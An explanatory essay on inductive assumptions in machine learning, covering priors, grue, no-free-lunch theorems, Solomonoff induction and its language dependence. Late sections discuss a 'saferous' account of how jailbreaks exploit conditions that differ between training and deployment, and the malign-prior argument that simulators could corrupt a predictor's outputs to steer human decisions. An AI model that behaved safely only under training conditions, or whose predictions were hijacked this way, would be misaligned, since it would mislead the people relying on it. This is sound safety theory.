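# Should AI systems inherit statistical assumptions that their designers cannot justify?

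## Why every learning system needs assumptions its data cannot supply

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A hospital's program uses the records of past patients to estimate the risk of a new patient. A language model trains on existing text and then produces sentences that nobody has written before. In both cases, the useful output goes beyond the data. Philosophers call this step inductive inference. Unlike deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

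Examples alone never determine what a learner should conclude about a case it hasn't seen. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that the data any learner receives, human or machine, will fit many possible solutions, so something else has to select one. That something is an inductive assumption, which is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit its data equally well. Machine-learning researchers usually call it an "inductive bias", where "bias" means a leaning, not unfairness.

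### Priors and updating

Bayesian statistics makes these assumptions explicit. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian reasoner spreads probability over the hypotheses in a distribution called the prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, when evidence arrives, the reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with it to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one.

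How much a reasoner can learn from data depends on their prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Suppose the reasoner gives each a probability of 1/8, and the first two bowls turn out tasty. That rules out six histories. The two that remain differ only in the third bowl, and each now has a probability of 1/2. The probability that the third bowl will be tasty is therefore 1/2, as it was before the first two were eaten.

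Another prior might give 0.3 to "always tasty", 0.3 to "never tasty", and divide the other 0.4 equally among the six mixed histories. After the same two bowls, the probability of a tasty third bowl is then about 82 per cent. With a prior of 0.02 on three tasty bowls and 0.18 on two tasty bowls followed by a bad one, the probability is 10 per cent. All three reasoners updated correctly on the same evidence.

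The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a scientist who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether the scientist should now be more confident that the next raven is black depends on the prior, and the rules of probability permit priors that give either answer. Philosophers call the question of which priors are acceptable the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. In the oatmeal case, spreading probability evenly over complete histories means that nothing the reasoner observes can change the forecast.

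### Hume's circle and Goodman's "grue"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what reasoning could support inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. That expectation seems to rest on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so the question becomes what argument supports that principle.

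Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding*, divides the objects of inquiry into relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry, and matters of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains his argument that neither pure reasoning nor experience can establish that nature will stay uniform. Pure reasoning can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Reasoning from experience would have to infer that nature will stay uniform from the fact that it has been so far, and that inference already assumes that it will. Hume concluded that habit, rather than reason, leads people to expect the future to resemble the past.

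Two centuries later, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty, one that remains even if nature is uniform. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university course notes, defines an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. A thousand observed emeralds that have all been green have therefore all been grue as well. Extending the first pattern predicts that the next emerald will be green, while extending the second predicts blue. The instruction to expect more of the same therefore gives no prediction until someone decides which similarities count.

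Calling "grue" an artificial, complicated word is a weaker objection than it seems, because two vocabularies can each look contrived when defined in terms of the other. *Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example in which the same eight situations are described in two ways. One vocabulary uses three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, and the other uses a, b and c, each of which combines the original features. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" is simply a in the second vocabulary, while y becomes the rule "an odd number of a, b and c are true".

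### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, the researchers David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalized the difficulty in no-free-lunch theorems, which show that, averaged over all possible targets, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version whose proof needs only counting.

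Suppose a learner must predict a function that assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs. The function can be written as a table with n rows, one for each input. After the learner observes m rows, each of the other n − m can still hold any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ tables fit the observations. Fixing the output for one unobserved input leaves n − m − 1 rows open and therefore kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ tables, whichever output is chosen. Any prediction for that input is therefore correct in exactly 1/k of the tables that fit the observations, however the learner arrived at it.

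Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 maps to 8 and 11 maps to 11, and must predict what 0 maps to. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion. For each possible output, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions, about 15 quintillion, map 0 to it.

Most people would still guess 0, on the strength of the rule f(x) = x. But consider this rival:

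f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic wraps round at 19, so 19 counts as 0. At each of the three observed points, one of the brackets is zero, so the added product vanishes and the rule returns x, fitting the data perfectly. At 0, the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so the rule predicts 9. Multiplied out, this rival rule is the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

A statistician might defend the straight line because it comes from a smaller family. There are 19² = 361 straight lines in this setting and 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three. Learning theorists have proved that a rule chosen from a small family will probably do about as well on fresh data as it did on the sample. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + bx + c. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that this family looks like cheating, since they built it after seeing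 the points. Yet someone could have chosen it beforehand, and the guarantee would then have been as good as the one for straight lines.

A small family of rules prevents overfitting, where a rule matches the sample but fails elsewhere, but not underfitting, where no rule in the family is close to the truth. Preferring low powers of x also fails as a general policy. For example, the function that returns 0 for inputs below ten and 10 for the rest is very easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

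A statistician can't avoid the problem by favoring no function over any other, either. A Bayesian who starts with equal probability on all 19¹⁹ functions still assigns probability 1/19 to each possible value at 0 after the three observations. Someone who randomly draws functions that fit the observations until one also passes a test on held-back points gets a function that matches those points but is random everywhere else.

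Researchers dispute how much the theorem proves. Wolpert summarized it as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives equal weight to every possible target, which is itself a strong assumption because it describes a universe so disordered that the past is no guide to anything. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify this weighting as much as anyone else needs to justify a different one. They make a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that any learner using only data will do badly in some situation where another learner does well. This is enough to show that a learner without assumptions is impossible, but it leaves open whether some assumptions are better than others. Wolpert's stronger claim can't settle that question without its own assumption about how to weight the targets.

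### Why past success does not supply the missing assumption

The obvious reply is that everyone knows the world is not random. *Limitations* gives this reply, arguing that since people can learn, the world cannot be random. On this view, a designer picks the assumptions that have worked before.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies when a learner generalizes from one problem to the next. Suppose a learner has seen the complete answers to ten problems of the 19-by-19 kind, and all ten were straight lines. The history of problems is itself a table, with one row per problem, and each row can hold any of the 19¹⁹ functions. By the same proof, each of these functions appears in the eleventh row of equally many tables that match the ten known rows. The ten straight lines are therefore evidence for an eleventh only if the learner already expects problems to resemble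 one another.

They then put the point in terms of evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day they all receive the same input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function in equal proportion, the survivors are no better prepared for a new number on day four, and one in 19 of them survives it, the rate expected by chance. Selection removes creatures as Bayesian updating removes hypotheses, and it cannot produce a leaning that was absent from the starting population.

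Real evolution did not start from such a population, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than elaborate ones. Functions that simple circuits can compute would therefore have been common from the start. Experience can sharpen an assumption that favors these functions, but it did not create it. Ebtekar and colleagues' own answer to the problem is a version of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs.

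Formal checking procedures have the same problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) considers a proposal that analysts adopt a method for deciding when their assumptions are adequate. Any such method must specify in advance what to check and what counts as adequate, and those choices need as much justification as the assumptions being checked.

### What "cannot justify" means

Here, a designer cannot justify an assumption if they have no non-circular argument that it is true. That is very different from having evidence that it is false. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction when he wrote that Hume had shown "not that inductive methods were false, but that their validity had never been established" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*).

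A circular argument can list its own conclusion among its premises, which makes it useless. It can also use a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable, as in "induction has worked up to now, so it will probably go on working". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard worry about this second kind, even though it looks more respectable. Someone who always expects patterns to reverse could argue in the same way that their method has nearly always failed, so by the method's own reasoning it will succeed next time.

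An assumption that lacks proof is different from one that the evidence contradicts. If a designer assumes that a thermometer's errors average out to zero, and then finds on fifty occasions that it reads two degrees higher than a reference instrument, the designer should drop the assumption. There is no comparable evidence against the assumption that tomorrow's readings will behave like today's, though there is no independent proof of it either. The designer relies on it even when judging the thermometer, by treating fifty past readings as a guide to the next. Some philosophers hold that a belief can be reasonable without a non-circular argument for it, so a designer's inability to justify an assumption does not by itself show that a system should not use it.

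### Three ways an AI system comes to hold an assumption

Designers write some assumptions in directly. A Bayesian program has no defined output until somebody supplies a prior, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, and many other standard methods need a stated family of candidate rules before they can run. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, a common prior for the weights is a bell curve centred on zero. This amounts to expecting that most features matter little. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most practitioners do not treat such a prior as a statement of belief, and may choose it because it makes the computation easier or limits the damage in the worst case. The mathematics can then show that the method works well if the family of candidates contains the truth, but the designer has to judge whether it does.

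Other assumptions come from a neural network's architecture and training procedure, and its designers may never have stated them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) lists many ways this happens. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. Penalties on large weights, the learning rate and the way engineers filter the data also favour some solutions over others. Engineers can impose the same assumption strictly or loosely. An engineer who thinks that rotating an image should not change its label can design a network whose output is unaffected by rotation, or can train an ordinary network on rotated copies and hope that it generalises. The strict version needs less data, but a physics program that enforces a symmetry perfectly cannot discover a phenomenon that breaks it.

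Networks can learn structure that no designer specified. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proves this for certain structured problems and finds it consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the kind of structure a network can learn still depends on its architecture and training algorithm.

A system can also absorb assumptions from human data. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for such assumptions in the language model GPT-4. They gave the model the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. They drew a new age at random from between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. If the model updates roughly as a Bayesian would, its answers move away from the starting numbers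 and settle on its prior. In a similar task with coin flips, its estimates moved towards coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails, as people's do. Its prior about the strength of causes also resembled people's. For coins and causes, the researchers could compare the model with people only by eye, from published charts.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests where language models get cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Developers train a language model first on a vast body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of instructions and answers (finetuning). The researchers finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction set and on the other's, using three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared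 a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only finetuning data, and random variation between runs made a small difference. On this evidence, the biases come mainly from before finetuning, and a developer who changed only the finetuning data would leave much of the pattern in place. However, the two base models differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of human writing from that of network design.

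## The preference for short programs

When two rules fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a preference known as Occam's razor. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned it into a mathematical method of prediction, which Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later. Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes advocates who think the method may solve the problem of induction, since it offers a single prior for every learning problem.

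### Programs as hypotheses

The method predicts a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) one at a time. Computers store all data as bits, so in principle the method applies to weather records, share prices or text, although someone has to choose how to encode them.

A hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives two examples in Python. A two-line program prints zeros forever, while a six-line program uses a counter to print ten zeros and then prints ones forever. Both programs fit data consisting of ten zeros.

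A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The rule comes from imagining a computer that takes its instructions from tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the first ℓ tosses produce a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^−ℓ. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the chance that such a computer prints something beginning with that sequence. A sequence therefore has a higher prior if a short program prints it, or if many different programs do. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

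Suppose the all-zeros program takes 10 bits and the program that switches to ones takes 20 (real programs would be longer). Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. If these were the only two programs, after ten zeros the odds would be 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is another zero, a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The full method does this with every program at once. Some programs use random bits, so they can represent chance processes, such as a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Program i assigns a probability μᵢ(x) to the sequence x seen so far, and the method adds these up in a weighted mixture:

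ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the mixture's probability for x followed by 1, divided by its probability for x. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, so programs that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the rest.

Sterkenburg sets out the main theorem about such mixtures. If any computable process generates the data, with or without an element of chance, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even if the forecaster doesn't know which process it is. The theorem assumes that some program could have produced the data, which is itself an inductive assumption, though a very broad one. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that statisticians are limited by computability but that, as far as he knew, nature is not.

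### The regret bound

Convergence is a long-run guarantee. A second result limits how much the mixture can lose along the way, without assuming anything about where the data come from.

It uses a score called log loss. When a forecaster gives probability p to the bit that then occurs, the loss is −log₂ p. The loss is 0 if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 10 bits if p was 1/1,024. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence x, so the losses add up to −log₂ μᵢ(x) for program i and −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture.

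The mixture is a sum in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x)

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is program i's total loss. The mixture's regret is the amount by which its loss exceeds program i's, so it is at most −log₂ w(i) on any sequence of any length. If w(i) is 2^−ℓ, the regret is at most ℓ bits.

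A 20-bit program that predicts a sequence perfectly has zero loss, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Over 1,000 predictions, that is at most 0.02 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit per prediction for someone who gives every bit a probability of 1/2. The mixture can also make at most 20 mistakes, because it loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general result that when a computable rule fixes the sequence, its Kolmogorov complexity limits the number of wrong predictions.

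Suppose the forecaster picked a different programming language, in which the same program needs 300 bits. The program's weight falls from about one in a million to about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, and the limit on the forecaster's loss rises to 300 bits, which is still a tiny average loss over a million predictions. But if there are only 200 bits of data, the guarantee is worthless, because a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would lose only 200 bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) likewise note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

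### Why the choice of language matters

The Solomonoff prior depends on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable interpreter. Choosing the machine amounts to choosing a programming language. There are infinitely many such languages, and each gives a different prior.

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Suppose an interpreter for language A takes 280 bits to write in language B. Any program in A then runs in B with the interpreter placed in front of it, so a 20-bit program in A needs at most 300 bits in B. The interpreter adds the same 280 bits to every program, so changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity, and the regret bound, by no more than a constant.

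However, it is easy to build a language in which that constant decides the prediction. In the old language, printing zeros forever takes 10 bits. We can define a new language in which a program starting with 0 prints ten zeros followed by endless ones, and a program starting with 1 runs whatever comes after the 1 as a program in the old language. The new language can still express everything the old one could, using programs at most one bit longer. But the switch to ones now has a weight of 1/2, while the all-zeros program takes 11 bits and has a weight of 1/2,048. After ten zeros, again counting only these two programs, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a one.

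If the eleventh bit is zero, the forecaster loses 10 bits at once and then recovers. The total loss is about 11 bits, which the regret bound allows. But another language could favour a switch after ten thousand zeros, or ten million. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue", and points out that Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer a "natural" machine over a gruesome one.

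Sterkenburg explains that the constant's importance depends on whether the languages or the data are fixed first. If someone fixes two languages and then collects more and more data, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks toward zero. If the data are fixed first, they can choose languages that make the difference as large as they like. A forecaster with a finite data set is in the second position. Muhlstein (2020) gives a similar result in *The Relativity of Induction*: for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, a suitable choice of language can give those hypotheses any relative lengths.

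Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing a machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor that takes a weighted average over every universal machine and proves that the result is another Solomonoff prior. Someone still has to choose the weights, which amounts to choosing a machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find the natural machines. He lets machines imitate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looks for the machines that come up most often in the long run, but the calculation has no stable answer. Leike and Hutter also consider accepting only machines for which some reference machine has a short interpreter, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

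The problem is worse for a system that acts as well as predicts. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, applies a universal prior to its surroundings and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that no invariance theorem can hold for it. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), they build a prior that puts most of its weight on one world. This world behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever if it ever departs from it.

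An agent with this "dogmatic" prior follows the policy unless the rewards it expects from doing so fall almost to zero. More experience doesn't help, because the threatening world and the ordinary one look identical to an agent that never departs from the policy. In one example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but it keeps to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. A pure predictor with a bad prior eventually receives the data that correct it, whereas an agent may never take the action that would reveal them. Forcing the agent to explore removes the dependence on the prior in the long run, but it requires actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

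### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever print the data seen so far, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable method can reliably predict every computable sequence.

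For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that prints a sequence the predictor fails to predict. At each step, the program runs the predictor to get its probability that the next bit is 1, then prints 1 if that probability is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is at least one bit per step, and its regret against the program that prints the sequence grows without limit.

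The resulting sequence can be very simple. Suppose a predictor uses past frequencies, so that after n bits, of which k were ones, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first probability is 1/2, so the procedure writes 0. The next is 1/3, so it writes 1. Then come 1/2 and 2/5, so it writes 0 and 1. The sequence continues as 010101…, and the predictor never learns the pattern. A designer could add alternation to the patterns that the predictor checks for, but the improved predictor would fail on a different sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* states that for every computable sequence there is some predictor that learns it, but for every computable predictor there is some computable sequence that it cannot predict at all.

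Levin's version of the theory relaxes the requirement. A program can approach the Solomonoff prior of a sequence from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print it. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how far it is from the true value. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to prove that the predictions are not computable even in this weaker sense. Anyone who wants a forecast must also decide when to stop the calculation. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

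### Neth's dilemma

One objection to Solomonoff induction is that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of language. Defenders' standard reply is that all Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and the standard reply is that people can compute approximations. Neth argues that defenders cannot use both replies together.

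Two Solomonoff priors converge because neither rules out anything that the other allows. Computable approximations lack this property. By Putnam's argument, each gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different ones. In an extreme case, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gives the endless sequence of zeros a probability of zero, while another who is certain that every bit will be zero gives it a probability of one. If they see nothing but zeros, they will disagree forever. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that when one prior allows something that another rules out, the first must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

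A defender could accept only approximations that rule out exactly the same things. But these approximations would all exclude some computable patterns before seeing any data, which is the kind of substantive assumption that Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that the Solomonoff prior could remain the agent's real opinion, with the approximation serving only as a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can hold an opinion that it could never compute or act on, though he does not prove that it can't. Two particular approximations may still converge, but the defender loses the guarantee that they will, which was the reason for not worrying about the choice of language.

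### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg questions whether the mixture's success has anything to do with simplicity. The proof of the regret bound requires only that w(i) be greater than zero. If the 10-bit and 20-bit programs swapped weights, the mixture would still converge on every computable source. Sterkenburg calls the property that matters universal dominance, meaning that the mixture gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any rival in the pool gives it. He also points out that many other sources of random bits could replace the imaginary computer's fair coin without changing the resulting class of predictors, and shorter programs would then no longer automatically get more weight.

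The weights decide how quickly the mixture learns, and a forecaster with limited data cares about little else. Someone who favours simplicity could use this to defend giving short programs high weights. But those weights speed up learning only if the truth can be written as a short program in the chosen language, and the theorems give no reason to expect that.

Solomonoff described his prior as a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this gives designers almost no guidance, since any working predictor counts as an approximation. For any such predictor, one can define a universal machine that, within a given limit on computing time, has time to run only that predictor. Requiring approximations to favour simplicity does not help either. Any forecaster's probabilities can be turned into a code in which likely outcomes have short descriptions, so every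 forecaster favours what is simple in some code. Sterkenburg advises designers to work out which assumptions their method makes and what kind of data those assumptions suit.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this. They too regard "simplicity" as a catch-all term for whatever a person prefers. They propose dropping the search for an absolute measure and favouring programs that are *accessible*, meaning easy to specify with the information one already has. They credit the underlying idea to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz.

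Ebtekar and colleagues use the text of *Hamlet* as an example. Someone with no other resources must write out the whole play. Someone with the right software can use a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". The length of the shortest instruction that retrieves the same text therefore depends on what they call the information vantage point.

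Formally, a vantage point is a universal machine U together with a store of data, q. For an AI system, q might hold its disks and a snapshot of the web. The predictor is Solomonoff's, except that every program can read q. In the earlier example, a program took 20 bits in one language and 300 in another. If q contains an interpreter for the first language, and pointing to it takes 15 bits, the program takes about 35 bits in the second language instead of 300.

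Their main theorem bounds the predictor's regret against any rival. K(x) is the predictor's total log loss on the data x, roughly the number of bits needed to specify x given q. K′(x) is its loss when it can also read the rival's code. The difference K(x) − K′(x) measures how much the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what q reveals. The theorem states that the regret is at most this difference plus a constant that depends only on U. A universal predictor that can read the rival's code can imitate the rival, so K′(x) exceeds the rival's loss by at most a constant. K(x) equals K′(x) plus the difference, so the bound follows.

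The new bound improves on the older one, which used the length of the rival's code. If a rival's code includes a million random digits, the older bound allows a regret of millions of bits, but the new bound stays small because the digits contain no information about the data. The theorem still allows a rival to win by a wide margin if its code contains next year's sports results, because that code contains a great deal of information about the data.

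A companion theorem shows that if a program of r bits generates such rivals from q and random bits, their code will, on average, contain at most about r bits of information about the data. An engineer who starts with the same information as the predictor and adds only a little new code should therefore not expect to beat it by much.

Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better than the predictor, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not show the predictor will be right. If the data were pure noise, neither the predictor nor any alternative would do better than a coin flip. They also give a version of the theorem in which a computable process generates the data. This version limits the regret against every rival, computable or not, but the limit depends on how complex the process is relative to the predictor, and nothing guarantees that this complexity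 is low. They prefer the first version because people know more about which methods they can use than about how the world works.

Applying the result to real engineers requires a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer could in principle simulate every physical process. Without it, a person might have a source of insight that no program using q could match. The result also assumes unlimited computing time. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the one in the theorem is uncomputable, and any version people can run has a Putnam sequence on which its regret grows without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues present the theorem as describing an ideal in the limit of infinite computation.

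The choice of language still matters too, though less, because the constant in the theorem depends on U, and the language that favours a switch to ones after ten zeros is also a universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone agree on a plain reference machine, perhaps one that is easy to build from physical parts, and keep their own preferred languages in q. This is sensible advice, and it makes most of the choice a factual question about what a system can look up. But the theorem also holds for a gruesome reference machine, with a different constant. The reason for choosing a plain one therefore has to come from outside the theorem, and Sterkenburg's objection still applies here.

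A predictor's probabilities also depend on how the designer arranges the data. Suppose a predictor has seen a long run of zeros. If the zeros are part of the sequence it is predicting, its probability for a 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the designer instead places the zeros in q and starts the predictor afresh, its probability for a 1 stays above some fixed level however long the run is, because a new sequence might follow a different rule. Both set-ups satisfy the theorem, but they differ in whether the old and new data count as one problem or two.

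The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a forecaster hedge by naming a probability, whereas many decisions need a definite answer. If the score is instead the number of wrong guesses, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which the ideal predictor gets every bit wrong, while one of the two fixed guesses, "always 0" or "always 1", gets at least half right. No program can print this sequence, so it does not contradict the earlier limit on mistakes, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally. They suspect that a similar bound holds for other scores, but have not proved one.

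They also adapt Goodman's puzzle to the training of AI systems. A response is "saferous" if it is safe and some condition holds, or if it is dangerous and the condition does not hold. If the condition holds throughout training but fails once people start using the system, every safe response in training is also saferous, so the training data support both descriptions equally. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a condition. A preference for accessible programs would favour "safe" over "saferous" if "safe" were the shorter description for the system, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is.

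## The argument that a simplicity prior can be manipulated

The choice of programming language is only one of the things that can go wrong with Solomonoff's prior. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the prior may also be "malign". Some of the short programs it favours could describe whole universes, whose inhabitants might have reasons to interfere with the predictions. Xu (2020) set out the argument in full in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Most of the debate has taken place in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

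The argument concerns predictions that people act on. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a person who will think for a year in a sealed room and then write down their conclusions. People outside don't want to wait, so they give a predictor data from a sensor and ask it what the person will write. Anyone who could control the prediction could control the advice that the people outside receive.

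### Universes as short programs

Xu lists several programs that could predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and another simulates the universe from its beginning. The last may be the shortest, because a universe can start in a simpler state than a planet, although the program must also specify where to find the keyboard. It would take vastly longer to run, but the Solomonoff prior depends only on a program's length.

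Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy out what the person types. Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show how such an indirect program could be shorter than a direct one. In python^10, every letter of an instruction must appear ten times in a row, but this rule does not apply to quoted text. Ordinary Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write nearly any long program in python^10 is therefore to write exec in 40 letters, followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. If python^10 had security features that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them.

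Xu estimates the length of a program for a universe with inhabitants using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Programmers who compete to write very short code have written the rule in 6 bytes, which may contain only about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take 8 bytes, and allows 2 bytes for a way to read bits from the grid, such as checking one cell at long intervals. Xu puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

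The next assumption is that intelligent life would evolve in some of these universes and gradually gain control of its surroundings. If the inhabitants discovered that their physics was simple, they would know that anyone using Solomonoff's prior gives their universe some weight. Some of them might try to exploit this. They could study other universes, look for people making important decisions with the prior, and copy those people's sensor data into places that a short program would be likely to read. They would copy the data accurately until the decision came, then write false data that served their own aims.

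Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then goes wrong need not be longer than one that keeps predicting well. It would be longer if it contained an instruction to switch, but this program contains only a simple universe, and the inhabitants of that universe plan the switch themselves.

### Comparing the description lengths

Until the inhabitants write something false, their program and the plain one make the same predictions, so both fit the data equally well. Their relative weight depends on their lengths. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

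| Program | What it has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Our universe's laws and starting state | 150 |
| | Where and how to read the sensor | 350 |
| | **Total** | **500** |
| Simulators | A simple universe and a way to read it | 128 |
| | The inhabitants decide to interfere | 10 |
| | They choose this sensor as their target | 330 |
| | **Total** | **468** |

The inhabitants' decisions reduce the program's weight as extra length would, even though they aren't part of its text. A one in 1,000 chance that they interfere would divide the weight by 1,000, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits. The simulators' program comes out 32 bits shorter than the plain one, so it outweighs it by about 4 billion to one.

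The plain program needs 500 bits to pick out the sensor from every place in every universe. The inhabitants need 330, because they consider only sensors that inform important decisions, made with a version of the prior that gives their own universe a high weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together, these guesses account for 30 to 40 of the 170 bits saved in the table. At least 130 would have to come from elsewhere, such as ignoring all the places that have no sensor. With these figures, the argument works only if the narrower search saves more than the 138 bits needed for the simple universe and its inhabitants' decision to interfere. If it saved only 120, the simulators' program would be 518 bits long, and the plain program would outweigh it by about 260,000 to one.

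Wyeth (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth had rejected the argument because the simulators also have to specify which planet they are targeting. But simulators would care only about planets with decision makers, which already gives them most of that information, whereas a plain program has to distinguish a robot's camera from the inside of a star. Wyeth cannot tell whether this saves more information than is needed to specify the simulators' physics. The argument also requires the simulators' intelligence to evolve without being written into the program. If a program had to include a definition of intelligence, it would be simpler to use that definition to point directly at the real decision maker.

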